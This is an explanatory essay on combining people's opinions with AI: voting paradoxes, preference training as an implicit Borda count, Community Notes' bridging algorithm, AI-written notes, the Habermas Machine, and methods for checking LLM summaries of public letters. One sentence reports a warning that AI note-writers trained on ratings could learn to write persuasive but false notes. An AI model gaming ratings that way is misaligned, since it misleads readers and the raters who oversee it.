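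Even if votes can't reveal a moral truth, they can show what people want, though this is harder than it sounds when there are more than two options. Suppose the council can close the street to all vehicles, admit only buses, or leave it open, and residents fall into three groups.

| Share of residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Close | Buses only | Leave open |
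| 33% | Buses only | Leave open | Close |
| 32% | Leave open | Close | Buses only |

The last group wants to drive there but, if they can't, would rather have a quiet street than one full of buses. In a straight choice, 67% of residents prefer closing the street to admitting only buses, 68% prefer admitting only buses to leaving it open, and 65% prefer leaving it open to closing it. These preferences form a Condorcet cycle, so whichever option the council chooses, about two-thirds of residents would prefer one of the others.

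The order of the votes then decides the outcome. If residents first choose between closing the street and allowing only buses, closing it wins but then loses to leaving it open. If they first choose between allowing only buses and leaving it open, allowing only buses wins but then loses to closing it. An AI system that compares options two at a time and keeps the winner would have the same fault, and its user would see only a clear final answer.

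A different rule, the Borda count, can avoid the cycle. It gives an option two points for each resident who ranks it first and one for each who ranks it second. Per hundred residents, closure gets 102 points, the buses-only option 101 and leaving the street open 97, so closure wins. But if the bus company withdraws, eliminating the buses-only option, leaving the street open beats closure by 65 to 35. Removing an option that was not going to win has reversed the result, although nobody has changed their mind about the other two.

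In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever rule escapes every such problem. Take any rule that turns people's rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, whatever those rankings are. Arrow's theorem is that the rule cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
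- No single person's ranking always decides the group's.

Majority voting on pairs fails to give a consistent ranking, while the Borda count breaks the second condition.

The theorem doesn't make every collective choice arbitrary. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that cycles disappear if the options lie along a line and everyone prefers options nearer their favourite. Here the line would run from open, through buses-only, to closed, but the residents who rank the buses-only option last break the pattern. Arrow's theorem also covers only rankings. A rule that uses the strength of people's preferences can meet equivalent versions of all three conditions, but somebody must decide how to compare one person's strong dislike with another's. A builder can at least test for a cycle by comparing every pair of options, and report one if it exists.

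### The discursive dilemma

Combining reasons creates a similar problem. Suppose everyone agrees that the council should close the street if and only if two claims are both true. Three groups of equal size judge the claims as follows.

| | Closure would make the air much cleaner | Much cleaner air is worth the longer journeys | Close the street |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Group B | Yes | No | No |
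| Group C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each group is consistent, but the majority accepts both reasons for closure and rejects closure itself. The philosopher Philip Pettit called this the discursive dilemma. In 2002, he and Christian List proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No rule that treats all people alike and all claims alike can turn every possible set of consistent opinions into a consistent group view.

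A language model could easily hide the dilemma. If it writes a well-argued group statement based on the majority view of each claim, the statement will recommend a closure that two-thirds of the group oppose. If it starts from the vote on closure, it may give reasons that most people reject. A system should therefore collect opinions on the reasons and the conclusion separately and point out when they conflict.

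Voting on the parts is usually more accurate for factual questions, but answers to questions of value can't be compared for accuracy. The dilemma in the table, however, depends partly on a factual question that the council can investigate. If measurements from similar towns show that the air would become much cleaner, group C would have no objection left and two-thirds would support closure. If they show that it wouldn't, group A would lose its reason and nobody would support closure.

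This is a further reason to split mixed questions into factual and value parts. The council can get the best available forecast of air quality and takings, then ask residents what they would want under several results. It might learn that 58% would support closure if takings fell by 5% and 41% if they fell by 20%. If the forecast later changes, the council will already know what residents would prefer.

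The split is never complete. The phrase "much cleaner" contains a judgement about how much is enough, so the survey should give figures. Residents who distrust the forecast may answer based on their own expectations. Whoever chooses the claims can leave out the ones that matter most to some residents, so those residents should help draft the questions.

### What each rule favours

Suppose 70 of 100 residents want a street closed every day and 30 never want it closed. Of these residents, 68 supporters and 2 opponents approve of a daily closure, while 42 supporters and 18 opponents (60% of each side) approve of a Sunday closure with access for disabled drivers.

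| Rule | Result | Favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | Daily closure, with 70% approval | The largest group | Ignores how strongly the minority cares |
| Averaging | 4.9 closed days a week | People with extreme wishes | Can produce an option nobody wants |
| Bridging | Sunday closure, with 60% approval on each side | Proposals both sides can accept | May find nothing acceptable |
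| Proportional representation | Of ten published statements, seven from supporters and three from opponents | Every sufficiently large group | Gives a list of views, not a decision |

Averaging works for quantities where a middle value makes sense, such as a budget. But it rewards exaggeration, because a resident who wants three closed days can lower the average more by asking for none.

Bridging gives each side a veto, even though it looks like the most conciliatory method. In a dispute over closing a street, for example, the street stays open if no proposal passes, which is what one side wanted. A builder who chooses bridging should therefore ask who benefits when no proposal passes.

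Majority rule is easier to defend when someone must decide and no compromise is available, as long as rights protect the minority from the worst outcomes. Proportional representation suits a report on what residents think. None of these choices is neutral, so the council should publicly explain the one it makes.

### The hidden vote in preference training

Developers of AI models often combine people's values without choosing a rule at all. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers. The standard method assumes that

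**probability that people prefer answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))**

Learning one set of scores from many people's comparisons treats them all as noisy reports of a single set of preferences. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed that when people disagree, the learned scores rank the answers exactly as a Borda count would, given unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Each answer's rank depends on how often people prefer it to each other answer, averaged over all the other answers.

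Their example is a chatbot that advises American students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from poorer families. Suppose the information is worth −1 to the 80% of users who find it a slight nuisance and +20 to the other 20%. Mentioning the grant has an average value of +3.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour leaving it out, so the chatbot learns to leave it out.

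The Borda count also has the problem from the street example. The other answers the developer included in the comparisons can affect which of two answers scores higher. People who understand this may have a reason to misreport their preferences.

Comparisons record which answer someone prefers but not by how much, so collecting more of them would not solve the Pell Grant problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average value from comparisons alone. They suggest learning a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range indicating disagreement. In a test on data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, a standard reward model preferred the harmful answer for 25.1% of prompts designed to elicit one. Judging each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2%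 to 66.2%. Using the low end could be wrong for the Pell Grant, because it would give extra weight to the users whom the information annoys.

Later work found further problems. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), by Luise Ge and colleagues, showed that when reward models score answers by a weighted sum of their features, the standard training method can rank one answer above another even when everyone consulted prefers the second. Paul Gölz, Nika Haghtalab and Kunhe Yang (2025) studied how far training methods can fall short of the highest achievable average satisfaction. In the worst cases, standard methods fall much further short than a method that looks for a policy no rival would beat in a vote. Worst-case results like these don't show how badly any particular chatbot serves its users.

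A developer can check whether groups disagree by recording who made each comparison, where privacy allows, and training a separate reward model for each group. Where the models' scores conflict, someone can then deliberately choose a rule for combining them.

### How Community Notes scores a note

The largest test of a deliberately chosen rule is Community Notes on X, formerly Twitter. Volunteers write short notes that correct misleading posts or add context to them, and other volunteers rate the notes. A note appears publicly only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. According to its *Community Notes* page, updated in September 2026, Meta now uses a similar system on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead of outside fact-checkers.

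Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original bridging algorithm, which they developed at Twitter. It counts a "helpful" rating as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0, and predicts the rating that user u gives note n as

**predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ**

Here μ is a baseline for all ratings, and iᵤ is the user's leniency. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ place the user and the note on a single line. If the user and note are on the same side, the product fᵤfₙ is positive and raises the prediction, and if they are on opposite sides, it is negative and lowers it. The note intercept, iₙ, is the helpfulness that remains after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. The algorithm infers positions on the line from which users rate the same notes alike, without labels for who is on the left or right.

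In the original version, a note appeared if its intercept was at least 0.40 and counted as unhelpful at −0.08 or below. Notes in between needed more ratings. Suppose the baseline is 0.2, all users are equally lenient, and half the users have a viewpoint of +1 and half −1. Ninety users at +1 rate a note helpful, and ten at −1 rate it unhelpful. To match these ratings, the predictions must be 1 for users at +1 and 0 for users at −1, which gives the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and an intercept of 0.3. The note stays hidden even though 90% of its raters found it helpful. A second note that 75% of each side find helpful has a viewpoint of 0 and an intercept of 0.55, so it appears.

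The example leaves out a penalty that pulls all these numbers towards zero. The penalty is five times stronger for the intercepts than for the viewpoints, so the model attributes ratings to viewpoint as far as it can before attributing them to a note's helpfulness. The penalty also keeps the scores of notes with few ratings low. The algorithm then removes users whose early ratings differ too often from the provisional results, and fits the model again. This protects against careless or hostile raters, but it can also exclude people who have good reasons to disagree.

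Before this algorithm, a note needed "helpful" ratings from 84% of its raters. In a survey experiment, Wojcik and colleagues found that notes chosen by that rule made people 22% less likely to agree with a misleading post, compared with 41% for notes chosen by bridging. The researchers used this survey to choose among several algorithms, which tends to exaggerate the chosen algorithm's effect. In the next survey, its notes made people about 26% less likely to agree. Democrats and Republicans also both found the bridging notes more helpful than the baselines, by about 3 and 10 percentage points respectively.

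*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) compares the months before and after the rule change. Raters became less cleanly divided into two camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Fewer notes received a verdict under the new rule. Independent evaluators rated a sample of notes from the later period somewhat higher, but the difference could be due to chance. Other features of the platform also changed during those months, so the new rule may not have caused the shift.

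### What bridging leaves unmoderated

In *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes written by March 2025. In all 13 countries where they could estimate users' politics, the line along which the algorithm places users closely matched the main political divide. Bridging therefore works much as intended. But only 12% of the notes that called a post misleading were ever shown, and 85% never received a verdict either way.

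Notes about elections appeared less often than other notes from the same weeks.

| Election | Election notes shown | All notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 6.9% | 14.7% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | 8.2% | 10.9% |
| France, 2024 | 12.8% | 16.8% |
| Germany, 2025 | 8.6% | 11.9% |

By comparison, 39% of notes about scams and impersonation appeared. Election notes may be worse on average, so these gaps don't prove that the algorithm hid accurate notes. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also found that only 21.3% of American notes citing professional fact-checkers appeared, and it seems unlikely that most of the others were wrong.

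The rule measures agreement, and a false claim that divides the parties will also divide people's opinions of its correction, so the rule may show no correction. Whether that is the right result depends on the dispute. It is reasonable if a post says that closing streets is wrong, but if a post gives a false polling date, voters need the correction whether or not both parties' supporters approve of it. Showing no correction can also mislead readers. Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that when some false headlines carry warnings, people find those without warnings more credible.

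A single line can also miss some kinds of agreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) fitted the model to 213 million ratings with two viewpoint factors instead of one. The main factor was left against right, and they interpreted the other as trust in institutions such as health agencies and established news media. Two conservatives who differ in that trust may disagree strongly about a note that cites a health agency. If both find it helpful anyway, they have bridged a real divide, but a model with only a political factor treats this as agreement between two similar people.

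Among heavily rated notes that barely divided people politically, X published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most disagreement on it. Some of the unpublished notes may be less helpful, and a stricter system that required agreement across both divides would publish even fewer notes. Someone has to decide which divisions a note must bridge, because that can't be determined from ratings alone.

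Agreement can also be temporary. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that 30.2% of publicly displayed notes later disappeared. Raters may have noticed real faults in them, or the display may have attracted partisans who voted them down.

### Unequal results from a cross-party procedure

A system that requires agreement from both sides can still correct one side more often than the other. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, studied 218,382 English-language notes from January 2023 to June 2024. Republicans wrote 60% of the posts for which users proposed notes, and 70% of the posts whose notes the algorithm rated helpful. The system flagged 2.3 Republican posts as misleading for every Democratic one.

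Posting volume doesn't explain the gap, because Democrats wrote more posts than Republicans in a random sample. Partisan note-writers whose attacks the other side would reject don't seem to explain it either, because the Republican share rose after the bridging step. Of the notes proposed on Republican posts, 10.4% succeeded, compared with 6.8% of those on Democratic posts.

Renault and colleagues conclude that Republicans shared more misleading content and that biased raters cannot explain the difference. This is probably right for the rating step, but bridging only filters the notes that people write. If Democrats wrote more notes or researched them better, they would find more of Republicans' real errors, and those notes would pass the filter. A random sample of posts from both parties, checked by a politically mixed group, would distinguish between the two explanations.

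Unequal totals of corrections do not show that a procedure is unfair, and making them equal would mean hiding valid corrections or publishing poor ones. Testing whether a system is politically even-handed therefore requires comparing how it treats similar cases.

### When AI writes the notes

X now lets AI systems write notes, while people still rate them. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025), a proposal co-written by X staff, argues that public trust depends on who judges the notes rather than who writes them.

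Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested this on the live platform. Between November 2025 and January 2026, their system searched for evidence and published 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts. They used 108,169 ratings to compare these with 1,332 human-written notes on the same posts. Raters on both the left and the right found the AI notes at least as helpful as the human ones. On a scale from 0 ("not helpful") to 100 ("helpful"), the AI notes scored about 10 points higher among neutral raters and 9.5 points higher among left-leaning raters, but only about 1 point higher among right-leaning raters.

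The AI notes appeared publicly less often than the human ones (13.1% against 18.0%). The AI system could write about a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and received fewer ratings, which lowers a note's score. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher (0.21 against 0.18).

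R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports the opposite ranking for the whole platform. From September 2025 to March 2026, 18.0% of AI notes appeared, compared with 8.9% of human ones. But AI and human writers mostly chose different posts, so these rates don't isolate the quality of the writing. Comparing notes on the same posts with the same raters is much more informative.

According to a headline listed on Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*, eight AI bots now write half of X's notes. In *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, DiResta (2026) reports that X runs the six that dominate. Thousands of people still judge the notes, but a few systems from one company increasingly determine which posts get notes and what evidence the notes cite. If those systems overlook the same kind of falsehood, raters will have no notes about it to approve.

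Li and colleagues warn that AI writers trained on these ratings could learn to write notes that are persuasive but false, or so inoffensive that they all sound alike. Ratings from both sides protect against partisan bias but not against an error that both sides find plausible. A platform should therefore have independent fact-checkers examine a random sample of the published notes.

### Choosing statements that represent groups in proportion

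The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator, searches for one statement that a whole group can endorse. When people disagree deeply, however, a single statement may satisfy nobody or leave out a minority. *Generative Social Choice* (2023), by Sara Fish and colleagues, introduced a method that instead produces several statements, each for a different part of the group.

Suppose the council wants five statements to represent its 400 letters, so each statement should represent 80 people. A language model reads the letters and writes a statement that some group of 80 writers would all rate highly, making the lowest rating in that group as high as it can. The procedure assigns the statement to the 80 people who would rate it highest and sets those people aside. It repeats these steps with the remaining 320 people, and so on until it has five statements.

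Fish and colleagues prove that the result is fair in a precise sense if the model performs its tasks perfectly. No 80 people can all rate their assigned statements below 7 out of 10 when there is another statement they would all rate at least 7. Suppose there were such a group. When the procedure first assigned a statement to one of its members, all 80 were still available, so the model could have written the statement they prefer. It must therefore have found one that at least 80 people rate 7 or higher. The procedure assigned that statement only to people who rate it at least 7, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in the group rates their assigned statement below 7.

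Majority rule doesn't give this protection, because 60% of the writers could supply all five statements. Bridging might leave out every strong opinion. The proportional method keeps strong opinions that enough people share, so it also shows the council what people disagree about.

The guarantee depends on the model predicting how people would rate statements they have never seen, so a group whose opinions it predicts badly may get a statement that represents them poorly. In a trial on how far chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by the five statements. That topic is less divisive than many. A harder test would use a more divisive one and measure satisfaction separately for each minority. In a 2025 follow-up, Niclas Boehmer, Sara Fish and Ariel Procaccia extended the guarantees to cover models that make limited errors and cases where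 the total length of the statements is capped. They tried the method with GPT-4o on suggestions for improving a city and on drug reviews.

The more statements the council publishes, the smaller a group can be and still be guaranteed one. Of the 400 letters, 30 come from people who cannot walk far from a parked car. With five statements, a group needs 80 members to be guaranteed one, so all 30 could go unrepresented. The council would have to publish at least 14 statements to guarantee them one. It could instead reserve a statement for them, but then it would be deciding whose needs deserve special protection.

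The method also represents the people who wrote letters rather than the town. If the cycling campaign persuades eighty members to send the same letter, it secures one of the five statements. Sampling residents at random would reduce this problem, as would weighting the letters before grouping them.

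## Writing a summary of many opinions

A set of representative statements shows the council what different groups think, but many councils will want one text that describes all four hundred letters. A language model can write it in seconds, but few people will compare the text with the letters, so it can omit opinions without anyone noticing. Some researchers have trained models to write statements that a group will endorse, and others have measured whose opinions such texts leave out.

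### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known system is a mediator from Google DeepMind named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in 2024 in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. A group of about five people spends roughly fifteen minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

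1. Each person privately writes an opinion of 10 to 200 words, usually with reasons.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person wrote.
4. A program treats the predicted rankings as ballots and holds a simulated election.
5. The participants rank the leading statements themselves, and the winner goes back to them.
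6. Each person privately criticises the winner. The machine uses the critiques to write and select new statements, and the participants vote again.

The election compares candidates in pairs, using a voting rule that stops near-copies from splitting the vote. Suppose sixty of a hundred people prefer a compromise to its rival, and the model has written the compromise in two almost identical versions. If everyone could vote for only one statement, each version might get thirty votes and lose to the rival, which gets forty. With pairwise comparisons, each version beats the rival by sixty to forty.

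But giving everyone an equal vote doesn't protect a minority. If three out of five people rank the same statement first, it beats every other statement by at least three to two, no matter how much the other two people dislike it. A minority can influence the result only if the model writes a compromise and some of the majority rank it highly.

The predicted ballots can also be wrong. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the machine's designers, warns that the second model may misjudge people from underrepresented groups or people who struggle to put their views into words. It suggests showing participants their predicted rankings and letting them correct mistakes.

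### What the experiments found

To compare the machine with people, the researchers recruited 75 groups of six and chose one member of each at random as mediator. The mediators received some training and a bonus for each statement their group preferred, but they were not professionals. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. This small advantage applies only to first drafts, because the human mediators had no critique round. The machine's statements were also about 20% longer, but participants still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length.

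A panel of 155 outside judges found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less like one person's opinion. Their ratings showed no significant difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view. The article's opening summary nevertheless lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages.

Critiques improved the statements. In three sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the first one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it simply because they had worked on it. To test this, the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques, but the machine used them for only some of the new statements. Participants ranked the statements that used the critiques higher than those that didn't.

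People's opinions also moved closer together. The researchers measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side, so a three-to-two split scores 20 points and a four-to-one split scores 60. Agreement rose by about 8 points on average, or roughly one person joining the majority in every five discussions. In one set of groups, the unanimous share rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

Agreement did not rise in 75 other groups whose members read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator. But in rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, people converged about as much as they did with the machine. The effect may therefore come from working with a joint statement, whoever writes it.

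Among discussions that began with a disagreement, the majority grew in 29% to 32%, while the minority grew in 20% to 26%. If people switched sides at random, majorities would tend to shrink, because they have more members to lose. The pull towards the majority is therefore stronger than it appears from these figures.

The statements themselves moved the other way, toward the minority. Tessler and colleagues used a language model to place each opinion and each group statement on a line between "for" and "against", then calculated how much weight each side had in a statement. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their weight was 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those written after the critiques. If the majority's opinions average +1 and the minority's −1, the statement moves from 0.42 to 0.28, a little closer to the middle.

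These weights describe only a statement's position. A statement that proposes closing the street on Sundays lies between the two sides even if it never mentions people who cannot walk far. Someone has to read the statement alongside the opinions to find out whether it kept the minority's reasons.

The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no evidence that slanted statements caused the shifts, though a test of this size could miss a modest effect. The assembly heard no expert evidence and the machine does not check facts, so a false belief the participants shared could have ended up in the statement they endorsed.

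### Endorsement without discussion

Critics object that none of this is deliberation. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), points out that participants write and vote alone, so nobody answers them and they never have to defend their reasons to someone who disagrees. He also objects that the procedure treats agreement as necessary. It always ends with a winning statement, whereas a real debate may end with both sides recognising that they cannot agree.

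He also criticises the machine's standard of fairness as utilitarian, meaning that it maximises the group's total satisfaction. This criticism applies better to a 2022 predecessor, which chose the statement with the highest average predicted approval, than to the 2024 machine, which uses rankings to choose.

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, adds in BLOG@CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the experiments did not measure trust, empathy or respect between participants. He warns that people who see an AI mediator as neutral may examine its statements less critically, and that the result could be a "consensus machine".

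Tessler and colleagues, who designed the machine, accept part of this in their 2026 paper. They agree that private mediation does little to build trust or empathy, but they think people may write more honestly when the others are not watching. In surveys after the original experiments, most participants felt that they had influenced the outcome, and almost none reported unwanted pressure. The designers also define common ground loosely enough to include statements like "The group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y", and describe the machine's output as a proposal for people to accept or reject.

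The last two points are a reasonable answer to the complaint about forced agreement, but not to the complaint about missing discussion. The groups without a mediator rated one another's opinions but could not reply to them, so the experiments did not compare the machine with a conversation. This matters to the council mainly if it presents the result as a public debate. A report on four hundred letters doesn't need to be a deliberation, but it does need to cover the opinions well. Optimising for endorsement can reduce coverage by favouring statements like "The town centre should work for all residents", which nearly everyone could endorse but from which the council would learn nothing.

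The designers expect the risk of such blandness to grow with the size of the group. As a remedy, they propose dividing 1,000 residents into 100 tables of ten and having the machine write a statement for each table, then merge the statements ten at a time. People could inspect the text at every stage, but small minorities might fare worse. Suppose the council divides its 400 letter-writers into 40 tables at random. About 45% of the tables will include none of the 30 people who cannot walk far, and 38% will include only one. If a table's statement tends to drop a point that only one person makes, most of the tables where someone raises this problem will drop it, even though 30 people raised it in total.

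There is still little evidence from real disputes. Palomo Hernández noted in 2025 that only the designers had tested the machine, and the designers' 2026 paper leaves open whether people would take part in good faith when the political stakes are real. The nearest field trial, reported by Andrew Konya and colleagues in 2025, used a different system. About 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders used language models and a bridging rule to produce joint statements, and at least 84% of participants on each side agreed with them. All the participants already worked for peace, so the result may not carry over to the general public.

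### Whose opinions the summaries miss

The most detailed study of missing opinions is *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* by Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), who collected 3,000 opinions from Americans, 300 on each of ten questions. Five questions were yes-or-no, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone, and five were open, such as how to improve tipping. Five models wrote 750 summaries of different-sized samples of these opinions.

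Another 4,500 people, six for each summary, then wrote their own opinion on the question and rated how well the summary reflected their view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether policymakers should use it. The summaries did not include these people's opinions, so the first rating measures how well a summary reflected the views of people who had not contributed to it.

General-purpose language models were poor substitutes for these human judges, as their ratings never correlated with people's above 0.4. The researchers therefore trained a small model on the human judgments. Its scores correlated with people's at about 0.48, which still leaves about three-quarters of the variation unexplained. The researchers used this model to score summaries by 18 models. Averaged over the four qualities, the scores ranged only from 0.550 to 0.622 on a scale from 0 to 1.

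To study minority opinions, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked the writers whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Every model's summaries represented the writers who said yes less well than the other writers. The gap was up to 0.08 for the question of whether the government's tariffs would help the country, and about 0.02 for the question of how AI had changed people's lives.

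A gap of 0.08 on the judge's scale is larger than it looks, because 0.125 on that scale equals one point on the raters' five-point scale. The gap is therefore about two-thirds of a point. It is also as large as the difference between the best and worst models' average scores, so switching to a better model would probably not remove it.

The researchers also looked for minorities by using software to flag the opinions on all ten questions whose text was most unlike the rest. The summaries represented these opinions less well by 0.036 on average, and by between 0.031 and 0.040 for every model. The average gap for randomly drawn groups of the same size was about 0.001, so chance does not explain the result.

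People who say they hold a minority opinion are not necessarily the ones the software identifies as statistically unusual. People often misjudge how common their opinion is, and someone can express a popular view in unusual words. The survey also asked people to compare themselves with the whole country, while the software compared them with the other writers. A council that checks for only one of these groups could therefore miss people in the other.

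All these gaps are based on scores from the trained judge, not from people who read a summary of their own opinions. We would expect some gap even in a fair summary, because giving each view space in proportion to its support leaves less for rare views. The scores don't show whether the summaries only gave rare views less space or left them out.

### The number and order of opinions

The summaries' average score improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not between 100 and 300. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of long inputs. Another possibility is that the first 100 opinions already include most of the common views. If 3% of people hold a view, a random sample of 100 people has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

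A larger sample is still more likely to include rare views. If one person in 200 holds a view, a sample of 100 has a 39% chance of including it and a sample of 300 has a 78% chance. An average over all writers barely changes whether or not the summary mentions such a view, so the plateau is not a good reason for the council to summarise only 100 of its letters.

The paper's introduction also says that summaries are sensitive to the order of the opinions. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), two of whom co-wrote that paper, repeat the claim in *Position*. But the test in the earlier paper's appendix found that opinions near the start of the list were represented no better or worse, on average, than those in the middle or at the end. The test covered two models and two questions, with the first 500 and then all 1,000 opinions as input.

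That test rules out a large, consistent advantage for any part of the list, at least for those two models. Shuffling the same letters could still produce a noticeably different summary, with different points missing each time. A council can easily test for this by having the model write three drafts, each from a new random order, and comparing them. Any point that appears in only one draft needs checking.

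### Summaries that are broader than their sources

A summary can distort an opinion by making it more general. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. The models often turned a finding about the people in a study into a claim about people in general, a past result into a present fact, or a result into a recommendation. Three of the models, including ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people. Asking the models to be accurate did not solve the problem.

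Their study covered science rather than public consultations, but summaries of letters can go wrong in the same ways. "62% of the letters support closure" becomes "residents support closure", although the town may be evenly divided. "Several writers missed a bus last winter" becomes "the buses are unreliable", which presents a few past experiences as a current fact. "Some writers would accept a trial" becomes "the council should hold a trial".

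Each of these changes makes the sentence shorter and smoother, so an editor may well approve of it. For every view in the summary, the writer should state who holds it and how many people do. If the writer can't give the number, they should write "at least one letter" or cut the sentence.

### Written summaries, selected opinions and counts

The council could also avoid a free-written summary. It could publish a selection of real letters, or count how many letters take each position.

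| Format | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Written summary | Connects reasons and can suggest compromises | Can lose or blur opinions unnoticed |
| Selected opinions | Keeps people's own words and reasons | Has room for only a few, so the selection rule matters |
| Counts by position | Shows the size of every position, however small | Omits most reasons and depends on the categories |

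*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (Hafid, Berriche and Cointet, 2026) compares rules for selecting real opinions. The data came from online discussions in which Americans wrote about the right to protest and voted on some of one another's opinions. A model filled in the missing votes. The researchers counted people as unrepresented if they approved of none of the selected opinions. On the more divisive questions, five opinions chosen at random left more than 20% of people unrepresented.

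Choosing the opinions with the most approval did no better than choosing at random, and sometimes did worse. As with majority rule, one large group that agrees can fill every place on the list. Rules that guarantee an opinion to every sufficiently large group with a shared view left the fewest people unrepresented when the list had room for only two or three opinions. Bridging did better than choosing by approval but worse than these rules. The pattern also held in data from an online citizens' assembly in the UK, but the researchers have not yet tried the rules in a live discussion.

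Enríquez and colleagues prefer that systems find agreement among opinions people have written, rather than generate a consensus for them. A quotation at least expresses a view someone actually holds. But quoting one vivid letter can make a position seem more common or more extreme than it is, and whoever decides how quotations are selected still influences the result. In a small town, a quotation can also identify its author, so the council should ask permission first.

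Counts correct the impression left by a vivid letter, and they may help people understand one another. Enríquez and colleagues cite an experiment in which seeing accurate charts of public opinion increased agreement between supporters of different parties. But sorting the letters correctly is difficult, especially for rare positions. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the letters that make a certain point and wrongly adds 2% of the others. If 30 of the 400 letters make the point, the model will count about 34, which is close enough. If only 8 do, it will count about 15, and about half of those will be mistakes. Someone should therefore read every letter the model assigns to a small category, which takes little time because there are few of them.

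The three formats work well together. The report can open with the counts, explain the reasons behind each position in prose, and quote a letter or two for each. Readers can then compare the prose with the counts and quotations, and the council has less reason to ask the model for a single consensus.

### Finding the opinions that were lost

The most direct way to check the summary is to compare it with the letters one point at a time. Ideally, the checker starts without having read the summary, because fluent text makes it easy to overlook what is missing.

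1. Take a random sample of letters, and add letters that are likely to get lost: those from people who say that few others share their view, and those that software flags as unusual.
2. List the distinct points in these letters, including reasons and conditions, and count the letters that make each one.
3. Look for each point in the summary. Mark it as kept, blurred (the topic appears but the view does not) or lost.
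4. Work backwards from each sentence of the summary to the letters that support it. Mark any sentence that no letter supports, or that claims more than the letters do.
5. Correct the summary, then ask some of the letter-writers whether it reflects what they wrote.

Suppose the council tries this on 20 letters, and the model writes: "Most residents support closing the main street, which would make it quieter and cleaner. Some shopkeepers fear losing trade, and the council should consider accessibility. A trial over one summer would let everyone judge the results, and better signs could guide drivers to car parks." For simplicity, the table lists one main point per letter.

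| Main point | Position | Letters | In the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| The street would be quieter and cleaner | For | 9 | Kept |
| Shops need early-morning deliveries | For | 2 | Lost |
| Shops will lose trade | Against | 5 | Kept |
| People who cannot walk far must be able to reach the door by car | Against | 2 | Blurred |
| Traffic will move to the road past the school | Against | 1 | Lost |
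| The council should try it for one summer first | Undecided | 1 | Kept |

The summary keeps the main point of 15 of the 20 letters. The word "accessibility" is too general to show what two of the writers need, and the summary omits the points about deliveries and the school.

Checking the summary against the letters reveals other faults. "Most residents" should be "11 of the 20 letters". No letter mentions signs, so the model added that idea. It may be a good one, but the council should not present it as something residents said. If only two of the five letters about lost trade came from shopkeepers, "some shopkeepers" is also wrong, because it makes a wider concern look like a business interest.

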